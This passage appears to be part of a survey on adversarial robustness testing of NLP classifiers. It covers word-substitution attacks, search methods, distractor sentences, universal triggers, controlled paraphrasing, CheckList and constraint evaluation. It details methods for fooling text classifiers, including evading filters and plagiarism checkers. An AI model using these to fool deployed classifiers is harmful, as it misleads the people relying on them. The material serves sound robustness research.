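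A word's vector neighbours are the same in every sentence, so a substitute may not fit the context. In an example from Jin and colleagues, TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks*, found that TextFooler had changed a description of a film as "a portrait of grace" to "a spitting of grace", presumably because of the phrase "spitting image".

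An earlier attack, in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), used the same kind of vectors to find at most eight close neighbours of a word. A language model then ranked them by how well they fitted the surrounding words, and the attack kept the best four.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words. The attack may also replace a name, place or other named entity with one of the same type that is common in texts with other labels. This can remove real evidence for the original label. In one of the paper's examples, the only change to a negative review replaced the rating "1/10" with "7", and a reader could reasonably change the label too.

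WordNet lists few synonyms for most words and none for many. SememePSO, the attack by Zang and colleagues, instead uses HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. One word may replace another if they are the same part of speech and at least one sense of each has the same sememes. On short film reviews, this rule gave an average of 11.0 substitutes per word, compared with 3.1 from WordNet and 3.3 from word vectors filtered by a language model.

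The longer lists also contain words that are looser matches in meaning. For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", WordNet gave no substitutes, while HowNet gave more than 55, including "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham". Zang and colleagues count these as appropriate. They don't change the sentiment, so a film review would keep its label, but they do change the kind of dish being described. The list would therefore be a poor choice for a task that depends on what the sentence says.

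BERT-Attack gets its substitutes from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) found that hiding the word to be replaced works badly, because if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", the model could just as easily predict "dog". The attack therefore feeds in the complete sentence and takes the most probable words at each position, so one run of the model gives candidates for the entire text. If BERT splits a word into several tokens, the attack combines the candidates for each token and keeps the combinations that are most probable under the language model.

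Such a model proposes words that fit the context, and "bad" fits a film review as well as "good" does. For sentiment tasks, Li, Ma and colleagues therefore remove antonyms with a dictionary, but they acknowledge that antonyms and unrelated words can still get through. Maheshwary and colleagues instead mask the word and put the original sentence next to the masked one, so that the model's input contains both the gap and the original word. This requires running the language model for every word the attack replaces.

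BERT-Attack otherwise resembles TextFooler. Both rank the words and then replace them greedily, but BERT-Attack ranks words by masking them and does not use a sentence encoder during the search. On IMDB, it cut BERT's accuracy to 11.4%, slightly below TextFooler's 13.6%, while changing 4.4% of the words instead of 6.1%. It needed 454 queries instead of 1,134. Both attacks use about 215 queries to rank the words of an average review, so BERT-Attack used roughly a quarter as many queries as TextFooler to try replacements.

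The advantage disappears when there is little context. In sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the attacks changed only the second sentence, which averages eight words. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 4.0%, and BERT-Attack reduced it to 7.4%. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest adding ordinary synonym lists for very short texts.

### Searching for positions and words

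TextFooler decides the order of the words before it knows whether they have useful substitutes. A word can matter a great deal to the prediction and still have no synonym that does any harm. PWWS avoids this by first finding the best substitute for every word, and then ranking the words by

H(w) = softmax(S)_w × ΔP_w

Here ΔP_w is the drop in the correct label's probability when the best substitute replaces w. S contains each word's saliency, which is the drop in that probability when an "unknown" token replaces the word. The softmax raises e to each saliency and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

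Suppose the best substitute for "good" lowers the probability by 0.28 and the best substitute for "surprisingly" lowers it by 0.30, while the words' saliencies are 0.35 and 0.08. The ratio of their scores is e^(0.35 − 0.08) × 0.28/0.30 = 1.22, so PWWS replaces "good" first, although its substitute lowers the probability slightly less. Saliencies lie between −1 and 1, so the weights are usually close together and the order mostly follows the measured drop in probability.

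Ren and colleagues compared different orders for replacing words, using the same synonyms each time. On IMDB, PWWS cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% while replacing 3.81% of the words. Ranking words by saliency alone cut accuracy to 9.64% and replaced 14.38% of the words. PWWS was less effective on AG's News, where it cut the accuracy of the same kind of network from 90.56% to 56.72%.

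All these searches are greedy, so they can miss substitutions that work only in combination. Population-based searches keep many texts and combine them. The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one word changed. In each generation it draws pairs of texts, favouring those closest to being misclassified, and builds a new text from each pair by taking each word at random from one of the two. It might combine "The movie was slow but surprisingly good" and "The film was slow but oddly good" into "The movie was slow but oddly good". It then replaces one more word in the new text. The search stops when the model misclassifies a text, or after 20 generations.

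The genetic attack fooled an LSTM on 97% of IMDB reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average, while applying the same replacement step greedily fooled it on 52%. On SNLI, the genetic attack succeeded on 70% of examples. BERT was more robust, and Li, Ma and colleagues found that it still had 45.7% accuracy under the genetic attack on a sample of 50 IMDB reviews. The attack took 6,493 queries and 43 minutes per review, compared with 42 seconds per review for TextFooler.

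SememePSO uses particle swarm optimisation, which also keeps 60 texts, called "particles". It records the best version of each text found so far and the best version across the whole swarm. In each round, it may copy some words into a text from that text's own best version and some from the swarm's best. Over the run, the chance of copying from the text's own best falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the chance of copying from the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the texts develop separately at first and converge later. The algorithm then makes a random replacement with a probability of 1 minus twice the share of words already changed, so these replacements stop once half the words differ from the original.

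SememePSO fooled BERT on 98.7% of IMDB reviews, 91.2% of short film reviews and 78.9% of SNLI pairs. Zang and colleagues also swapped the parts of their attack, which shows how much each contributes. On the short reviews, WordNet synonyms with a greedy search succeeded on 64.6%. Changing only the substitutes to HowNet raised this to 74.8%, and changing only the search to particle swarm raised it to 80.9%. Each change was worth about the same whether or not the other was in place. (Two other combinations in the same table, vectors with particle swarm and HowNet with the genetic search, have identical figures in all six columns, which looks like a copying error.)

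That comparison lacks a strong simple search, although it makes particle swarm look well worth the computation. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compares several searches over identical sets of allowed texts. The table gives their success rates against BERT, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. MR is the set of single-sentence film reviews, and Yelp reviews are much longer. "Greedy" here means trying every substitute for every word in each round, and the beam search keeps the eight best texts instead of one.

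| Search | MR, vectors | MR, HowNet | Yelp, vectors | Yelp, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 17.6% (12) | 48.8% (49) | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) |
| Ranking by deletion | 17.0% (29) | 53.6% (59) | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) |
| PWWS ranking | 21.0% (41) | 73.6% (205) | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) |
| Greedy | 20.6% (35) | 78.6% (214) | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam search | 21.8% (175) | 81.2% (632) | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) |
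| Genetic | 21.8% (516) | 80.0% (1,670) | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 82.4% (2,039) | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) |

Across all tests, particle swarm search succeeded on an average of only 1.2% more texts than beam search and used 6.3 times as many queries, leaving out one extreme case. Genetic search usually used more queries than beam search and beat it in only one of 15 comparisons.

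The results differ more between columns than between rows. On MR, no search got above 22% with the vector neighbours, for which Yoo and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. With HowNet, which had no such limit on individual words, even trying words in random order reached 48.8%. The order in which words are tried also matters less when there are few substitutes. On MR with vectors, a random order did as well as ranking by deletion, whereas on Yelp with HowNet it fell almost 20 points behind.

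### What strict constraints leave

HotFlip, the gradient method from the section on character edits, also works on words, with a gradient entry for every word in the vocabulary instead of every character. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this on a convolutional network that labels film reviews from SST as positive or negative. They required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, and they ruled out stop words and other forms of the same word, such as "films" for "film". With one or two replacements per review, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test items that the network had classified correctly.

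Some of the 41 are convincing. One negative review remarked that "Enigma" was a good name for such an obtuse film. Replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the network's answer, even though the stronger compliment was still about the name.

The 2% rate is far below TextFooler's 87%, and loose constraints probably account for much of the difference. In *SemAttack*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) used word-level HotFlip without these strict constraints against a BERT classifier for Yelp reviews. The attack succeeded on 71.5% of the reviews and changed 14.9% of the words. The model and data differed, so the comparison is only rough.

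To isolate the effect of the constraints, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, kept TextFooler's search and changed only its constraints. They raised the similarity thresholds to the level at which people agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) likewise concludes that published success rates may overstate what the attacks can do.

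Unequal constraints can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler had a higher success rate than the genetic attack on IMDB, 99.7% against 97.0%. Morris and colleagues point out that TextFooler accepted word pairs with a similarity as low as 0.5 (Jin and colleagues give 0.7), while the genetic attack required at least 0.75. Under equal constraints, the genetic search succeeded more often.

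A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a model misreads true synonyms, since people judge that many of the substitutions change the meaning. But 2% underestimates how often a fair substitution exists, because HotFlip stopped after two replacements and relied on gradient estimates that can miss the best word, and because a strict threshold also rejects good substitutes. In one fair failure under the stricter rules of Morris and colleagues, BERT changed its label for a review beginning "Skip the film" from negative to positive when "films" replaced "film". A tester can run the same search at two thresholds and report both rates to show how much a result depends on the constraints.

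### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on access to the model. A tester who has its weights can use HotFlip or SemAttack, which Wang, Xu and colleagues designed to deal with the rounding problem in embedding space. SemAttack shifts the text's embeddings towards a wrong label, with a penalty on the size of the shift. It then rounds each shifted embedding to the nearest of the original word's allowed substitutes, instead of to the nearest word in the vocabulary, and repeats. On Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, it cut BERT's accuracy from 70.6% to 2.4% by changing fewer than 5% of the words. Gradients are less useful for ranking words by importance. In 12 of 15 comparisons by Yoo and colleagues, deleting words or replacing them with an "unknown" token worked at least as well.

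TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and the population-based searches all need the model's probabilities. They don't work as described when the model returns only a label, because deleting a single word seldom changes the label and so gives too little information to rank the words. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) reverses the procedure. The attack picks 30% of the positions at random and substitutes synonyms until the label is wrong. It then restores the original words one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original, and finally runs a genetic search.

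When the model's probabilities are available, the choice of search depends on the length of the text and the number of queries the tester can make. Suppose a sentence has ten words, each with ten substitutes. Ranking the words by deleting each in turn takes ten queries, and trying every substitute at every position takes another 100. A greedy search that makes two replacements takes about 200 queries, and a beam search of width eight takes about 900. All of these are practical, and Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two.

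Ranking and replacing every word in a 200-word review takes at most 2,200 queries. A greedy search takes about 2,000 queries per replacement, so ten replacements take around 20,000, or nearly 150,000 with a beam of eight. The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text for a ranked search, but with the square of the length for greedy and beam search, because longer texts have more positions to try and usually need more replacements. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend ranked searches for anything longer than a few sentences, and beam search or particle swarm only when the number of queries doesn't matter.

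Very small query budgets are an exception. Ranking the words of a 200-word review by deleting each in turn takes 200 queries before the first replacement, so a tester limited to 100 queries does better to replace words in random order, or to rank them by gradient if the model's weights are available.

The source of substitutes should depend on the task. Sentiment labels stay correct under loose replacements as long as antonyms are excluded, so HowNet or a masked language model is a reasonable choice. Judging whether one sentence follows from another requires much closer synonyms. Jin and colleagues give the premise "a kid with red hat is running", from which it follows that a kid is running. If "girl" replaces "kid" in the conclusion, it no longer follows, so a model that changes its answer is right.

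## Testing with rewritten, added and mixed text

Word-substitution attacks keep a sentence's structure. However many words TextFooler replaces in "The film was slow but surprisingly good", the criticism still comes before the praise. Another writer might have put the praise first, used a chattier style or mentioned the queue outside the cinema. Testing how a model handles such changes in syntax, order, style and irrelevant context requires rewriting the sentence or adding text to it.

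### Adding a distracting sentence

Adding text avoids the hardest part of rewriting, which is keeping the meaning. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of paragraphs from SQuAD, a dataset of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every answer in SQuAD is a stretch of words from the original paragraph.

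Their main method, AddSent, builds the extra sentence from the question. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" it works like this:

1. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with close neighbours in a table of word vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It takes a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, here "Central Park".
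3. It applies one of about 50 hand-written rules to turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers correct the grammar, which gives up to five versions, and other workers throw out any that are still ungrammatical or that conflict with the right answer.

AddSent then tries the remaining versions on the model and keeps the one that hurts its performance most. The right answer stays the same because the distractor answers a different question, about NBC and foreign distribution. This holds only if the first step changes the question's meaning. Jia and Liang checked 100 distractors that had fooled one model and found one case where the meaning had not changed, because AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

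Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. Across 16 published models, the average fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When they added one approved sentence at random, without querying the model, the average was 46.6, so about three quarters of the fall required no search. By contrast, TextFooler, which substitutes words, did far less harm to BERT when it chose words at random.

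People's F1 fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5. But AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions, so it also counts ordinary mistakes. With one random distractor, people scored 89.2. The distractor was the source of 96.6% of the models' wrong answers, compared with 27.3% of the people's.

Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability. An overstable model misses a difference that matters, as when it accepts the NBC sentence as an answer. A similar distractor for the film review might be "The trailer before it was terrible", which a model could easily count against the film being reviewed. The opposite weakness is oversensitivity, where a model reacts to a difference that doesn't matter, for example by changing its label when "decent" replaces "good".

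A second method, AddAny, searches for any ten words that lower a model's score, grammatical or not. It cut the average F1 of four models to below 7, but the gibberish worked mainly on the model it was tuned to. Strings tuned to one model cut its F1 to 4.8, while an ensemble of the same design still scored 46.4 on them. The grammatical distractors transferred much better, with the same two systems scoring 34.3 and 37.4.

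### One phrase for many inputs

AddSent needs a new distractor for each question. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for a single short phrase that would push a model towards a chosen wrong answer on any input. Their search starts by putting a filler such as "the the the" in front of every text in a batch. It then replaces the filler words using HotFlip's gradient estimate, but it averages the gradient over the whole batch and lowers the loss for the wrong label instead of raising the loss for the right one.

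For film reviews, the search excluded words that express sentiment, because "awful" in front of a positive review would be real evidence against the film. It still found three unrelated words that cut an LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word cut accuracy to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%.

Gradients are needed only to find a trigger, and a trigger found on one model often works on others. On SNLI, Wallace and colleagues used two models to find single words to put before the second sentence, then tried them on a third model. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, "nobody" reduced the third model's accuracy from 90.88% to 0.50%. Adding "nobody" arguably changes what the sentence claims, but "championship" reduced accuracy to 0.77% without obviously changing the claim.

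Because the same word works on nearly every such pair, it reveals a general pattern in the model's behavior. Wallace and colleagues traced this pattern to biases in SNLI. Filters can easily detect nonsense triggers, so later papers, including *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), search for phrases that read naturally.

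### Rewriting a sentence under control

A simple way to rewrite a sentence is back-translation, which translates it into another language and back. But the tester can't choose what changes, and often only a few words change. Three systems add a control signal. The outputs in the table are invented.

| System | Input | Control signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | A sentence | An outline of the new grammar | Though slow, the film was surprisingly good |
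| CAT-Gen | A review | A new product category | The kettle was slow but surprisingly good |
| TAILOR | A sentence with its phrases labelled by role | Changes to the labels, such as past to present | The film is slow but surprisingly good |

SCPN stands for "syntactically controlled paraphrase network". In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained it on over 50 million paraphrase pairs made by back-translation from Czech. A parser labelled the grammar of each sentence so that the network could learn to produce a paraphrase with a given structure. The tester supplies only the top two levels of the grammatical tree, such as "subordinate clause, comma, noun phrase, verb phrase". One network expands this outline into a full tree, and a second writes the paraphrase from that tree.

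SCPN paraphrased each film review from SST using ten outlines. A review counted as broken if an LSTM labelled the original correctly but mislabelled at least one paraphrase. SCPN broke 41.8% of reviews, while ten back-translations of each broke 20.2%. Crowd workers agreed with the original label for 77.1% of the SCPN paraphrases that the LSTM mislabelled and 68.1% of the back-translated ones. Multiplying the two rates for each method gives a rough estimate of the share of reviews broken by a paraphrase that kept the original label, which is 32% for SCPN and 14% for back-translation.

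The invalid paraphrases often come from forcing a sentence into an unsuitable outline. One statement that began "you seem to be an excellent burglar" turned into "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" A classifier that changes its prediction on such a text has not failed the test.

*CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) changes an attribute of a text that should be unrelated to its label. The texts are Amazon reviews, the attribute is the product category, and the label is the sentiment. The system rewrites a review for each of the other nine categories and keeps the version with the highest loss for the original label. It can therefore change many words at once, in ways that no list of synonyms would allow.

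The method assumes that the sentiment stays the same, which is doubtful in some cases. A positive review of a knife said that the owner "only switched" out of boredom. In the version for phones, the product is a case and the phrase becomes "only problem". The classifier labeled the new text negative, and some readers might too. Even in the invented kettle review, slowness is a more serious fault than it was for the film.

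This doubt also affects the main evidence that the attacks are strong. When Wang and colleagues retrained the classifier, it correctly labelled 84.7% of the TextFooler examples that had fooled it before, but only 49.3% of CAT-Gen's. They conclude that CAT-Gen's examples are more robust. Examples whose true label had changed would produce the same pattern, because a good model's predictions should still differ from the original labels, which would now be wrong.

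*Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives finer control, starting from an analysis of who did what to whom, and where. In "In the operating room, the doctor comforted the athlete", the doctor is the agent, the athlete is the patient and the operating room is the location. Each phrase gets a code with its role and some or all of its wording, and the verb gets a code for tense and voice. The tester edits the codes, and a language model writes a sentence to match.

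Changing "the doctor comforted the athlete" to the passive voice keeps its meaning, while swapping the agent and patient gives "the athlete comforted the doctor", which reverses it. One tool can therefore make both edits that keep the meaning and edits that change it, but its output doesn't always match the codes. In a test with random changes to the codes, some of them impossible to satisfy, the output had the requested tense 80.3% of the time and the requested roles 70.5% of the time.

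A tester can now ask a general language model for most of these rewrites, as *When is Routing Meaningful?* did at its five levels. The output needs checking for the same reasons.

### Searching at several levels at once

SCPN changes the structure of a sentence and TextFooler changes its words, but a model may only fail when both change. MAYA, by Chen, Su and Wei (2021), in *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning*, searches over both. Each round has three steps:

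1. A parser divides the sentence into phrases. Paraphrasing systems rewrite each phrase and the whole sentence, and MAYA discards rewrites that add grammatical errors. It also makes one copy of the sentence for each word, with that word masked.
2. It queries the model on all of these texts. If any rewrites change the label, it returns the one closest in meaning to the original.
3. Otherwise it finds the text that lowers the model's confidence most. If this is a masked copy, a language model proposes ten words for the gap, and MAYA tries them. The best complete sentence starts the next round.

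For the film review, the first round might turn "surprisingly good" into "better than expected", and the second might replace "slow" with "sluggish". MAYA leaves out character edits because Chen and colleagues consider them ungrammatical and easy to defend against.

MAYA, which both rewrites phrases and replaces words, fooled BERT on 98.81% of single-sentence film reviews. The rate was 51.90% with phrase rewrites alone and 90.36% for BERT-Attack, which replaces only words. MAYA also used slightly fewer queries than BERT-Attack, 71 against 81 on average, and its texts were more fluent as measured by a language model. Some of MAYA's advantage comes from having more candidate texts to choose from. It prefers the rewrite closest to the original, but that rewrite may still differ noticeably from it.

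### Testing one ability at a time

An attack can succeed through any failure, so its success rate gives little information about what the model can't do. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a method adapted from software testing that starts with a list of abilities. The abilities form the rows of a matrix, and three types of test form the columns.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple texts with known labels. An invariance test makes edits that preserve the label and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test makes an edit that should move the output in a known direction or to a known new label. The table shows part of the matrix for the film review.

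| Ability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "The film was good" is positive | "The film" becomes "This film" | Add "I loved it"; the positive score must not fall |
| Robustness | | "good" becomes "godo" | |
| Names | | Add "shot in Rome", then change "Rome" to "Oslo" | |
| Negation | "The film was not good" is negative | | "but surprisingly good" becomes "and not good"; the label must become negative |

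Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs, so they don't always need labelled data. Ribeiro and colleagues ran them on unlabelled tweets to airlines. To avoid counting very small changes, they recorded an invariance failure only if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. They wrote the minimum functionality tests using templates with slots. A template with 5 negations, 10 verbs and 20 nouns gives 1,000 sentences, which helps catch a model that handles "didn't love" but not "can't say I love".

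The next table shows failure rates for three commercial sentiment services, as they were in November 2019, and for BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on film reviews.

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring letters | Invariance | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Change a place name | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
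| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| "The food is not poor" | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | Minimum functionality | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

These systems are long out of date, but the gap between their results on these tests and their ordinary accuracy still matters. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the standard test reviews that contained a negation, but failed 84.8% of the tests in the last row. Real reviews usually contain other clues to the sentiment, which the templates leave out.

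Much of CheckList's value seems to come from its list of abilities. In a trial with 18 practitioners, those without guidance found an average of 2.2 significant bugs in two hours. Those who had the list found 5.5, and those who also had the templates found 6.2.

### Edits that change the right answer

A counterfactual edit changes a text slightly to see what the model would answer if one thing were different, and the right answer may change with it. A contrast set is a collection of such edits to the items of an existing test set, and most of the edits change the right answer. Experts wrote the first contrast sets by hand, which was slow. Ross and colleagues cite 10 to 15 minutes per edit for a task that involves labelling sentence grammar. *AutoCAD* (2022) adds that people tend to repeat the same few kinds of edit, which can introduce new accidental patterns.

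Ross and colleagues used TAILOR to make contrast sets automatically. One question in BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about paragraphs, is whether the comic-book character Deadpool has a child, and the answer is yes. TAILOR replaced Deadpool with "his bride", another person in the paragraph, which changes the answer to no. For 82% of the BoolQ items they inspected, the edit changed the answer and needed at most minor corrections. A model with 83% accuracy on the original questions scored 65% on both TAILOR's set and the handmade one. Ross and colleagues warn that a low score alone doesn't show that a contrast set is good, since its makers could aim every edit at a known weakness.

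Polyjuice, by Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), is a more general generator. It is a GPT-2 model trained on pairs of related sentences so that the user can choose the type of edit and its location. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) used eight types of edit, including negation, insertion, deletion and shuffling. The user chooses the location by replacing part of the sentence with a blank marker. Some outputs contain leftover markers, which *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) had to delete.

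Polyjuice might turn the film review into any of these:

- Negation: "The film was slow and not good"
- Deletion: "The film was slow"
- Insertion: "The film was slow but surprisingly good in places"

The first is negative, the second probably is, and people might disagree about the third. Polyjuice doesn't supply the new label, so people still have to, as *AutoCAD* notes. It also generates its edits without using the model under test. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes how a tester who wants failures can run the model afterwards and keep the edits that change its prediction most.

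### Passing a test by ignoring the input

A model passes an invariance test if f(x′) = f(x), whether or not either answer is right, so a program that labels every review "positive" passes every invariance test. If the edit changes the correct answer to y′, the model passes only if f(x′) = y′. A model might label a review positive whenever it contains the word "good". It would pass with "Though slow, the film was surprisingly good" and with a typo in any other word, but it would also label "The film was slow and not good" positive.

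Real models can learn to ignore text in this way. Jia and Liang retrained a reading model on paragraphs with distractors at the end, and its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractor to the start and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original model. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

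A model can also take the opposite shortcut and treat any "not" as a difference in meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a RoBERTa classifier that may have done this. The classifier decides whether two questions ask the same thing. It never failed when adding "not" made the questions different, as in questions about becoming "a biased person" and "a person who is not biased". But it failed 88.6% of the time when the questions meant the same despite the "not", as with "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative". A tester who had run only the first test would have concluded that the model understood negation.

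The two kinds of test are therefore most useful together on the same items. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) reported that no known reading comprehension dataset combined them. Results also depend on whether texts are scored singly or in pairs. Suppose 100 reviews each have a counterfactual with the opposite label. A program that always answers "positive" gets one text right in each pair, which is 50% accuracy. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, the program scores zero.

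## Checking that a perturbed text is a fair test

Every test described so far depends on knowing the right answer for the perturbed text. If an edit changes that answer and nobody notices, the test marks a model wrong for answering the new text correctly. Others can look for such mistakes only if they can rerun the test, so the tester has to describe it in enough detail for them to do so.

### Writing a test down

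TextAttack splits every attack into four parts. The goal function decides whether an output counts as a success. The transformation proposes changed texts, the constraints reject proposals that break a rule, and the search method decides which of the remaining texts to try. The transformation and the constraints together define the allowed set. If T(x) contains every text that the transformation can produce from x, and each constraint C is either true or false for a pair of texts, then

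A(x) = { x′ ∈ T(x) : C₁(x, x′), …, Cₘ(x, x′) are all true }

The table fills in the four parts for TextFooler, the word-substitution attack, as TextAttack implements it.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label |
| Transformation | Replace a word with one of its 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors |
| Constraints on words | Cosine similarity of at least 0.5; same part of speech, except that nouns and verbs may replace each other; no stop words; no word replaced twice |
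| Constraints on the text | Angular similarity of at least 0.84 between sentence vectors, over a 15-word window; in sentence pairs, only the second sentence may change |
| Search | Rank the words by deleting each in turn, then replace them greedily |

The sentence-similarity check skips texts shorter than 15 words, so it would never run on the seven-word film review. It also compares each new text with the previous version instead of the original, which lets changes accumulate. One replacement may turn the sentence vector by up to about 29 degrees, so three could in principle turn it by about 86.

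The threshold of 0.84 comes from an error in TextFooler's original code. Angular similarity should equal 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two vectors in radians. The code left out the division by π and required 1 − θ to be at least 0.5. That allows angles of up to 0.5 radians, where the correct angular similarity is 1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.84. The cosine of that angle is about 0.88, so a tester who mistook 0.84 for a cosine threshold would run a looser test.

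TextAttack advises against comparing its ready-made attacks in their default form, because their constraints differ. For example, it lists no similarity check for PWWS.

### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds. Each version of the film review below breaks one of them.

| Constraint | What it requires | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text means the same as before | The film was short but surprisingly good |
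| Grammar | The edit adds no grammatical errors | The film were slow but surprisingly good |
| Overlap | Few characters differ from the original | Th3 fillm wuz sl0w butt suprizingly g00d |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect an edit | The photoplay was slow but surprisingly good |

The purpose of the test determines which constraints it needs. A plagiarist trying to get past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. People who download an illegal PDF know that it has been altered and don't mind, so an attack on a filter for such files can make the changes obvious. A misspelling test usually limits the edit distance but doesn't require correct grammar, while a paraphrase test requires correct grammar but usually doesn't limit the edit distance.

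A perturbation can keep a text's meaning and still change its correct label. If the task is to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer.

### How raters judged two attacks

Morris and colleagues checked whether TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues meet their intended constraints. They ran TextFooler against BERT and the genetic attack against an LSTM. For each attack and dataset, ten crowd workers judged each of 100 successful examples. The workers saw the original and perturbed texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

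Morris and colleagues required an average rating of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler scored 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one review, TextFooler replaced "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" with "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, as many readers would.

An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the perturbed text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Morris and colleagues give an overall figure of 38% in their abstract. Many were errors people rarely make. Uses of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294 across 3,115 examples.

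To test whether the altered text looked suspicious, they mixed original film reviews with TextFooler's versions and asked workers which ones a computer had altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but mistook 43% of the altered reviews for originals.

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that match human judgement by asking workers about pairs of words and about texts generated at several levels of similarity. Workers agreed on average that the meaning was the same when the cosine similarity was at least 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole texts, with text similarity measured by a different sentence encoder from TextFooler's. The table shows the results of adding these thresholds and the grammar checker to TextFooler. The raters did not score SNLI or MNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs.

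| Dataset | Meaning score, original | Meaning score, tightened | Success rate, original | Success rate, tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | | | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | | | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold accounts for most of the fall in the attack's success rate. When Morris and colleagues removed it from the tightened attack, the success rate on the short film reviews rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold instead raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

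*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) finds that word thresholds may remove antonyms and random words but fail to remove synonyms of the wrong sense. For example, "layer" is a synonym of "film" when it means a thin coating, but not in a film review.

Morris and colleagues reversed the published ranking of TextFooler and the genetic attack by giving both searches the same constraints. With TextFooler's original constraints, its greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of short film reviews and the genetic search on 95.0%. With tighter constraints, the rates fell to 10.6% and 12.0%. Tightening the constraints therefore lowered the success rate by more than 80 points, while the two searches differed by less than 4 points under either set of constraints.

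The genetic search also needed 42 times as many queries under the loose constraints and 164 times as many under the strict ones.

### Why TextFooler's own evaluation looked better

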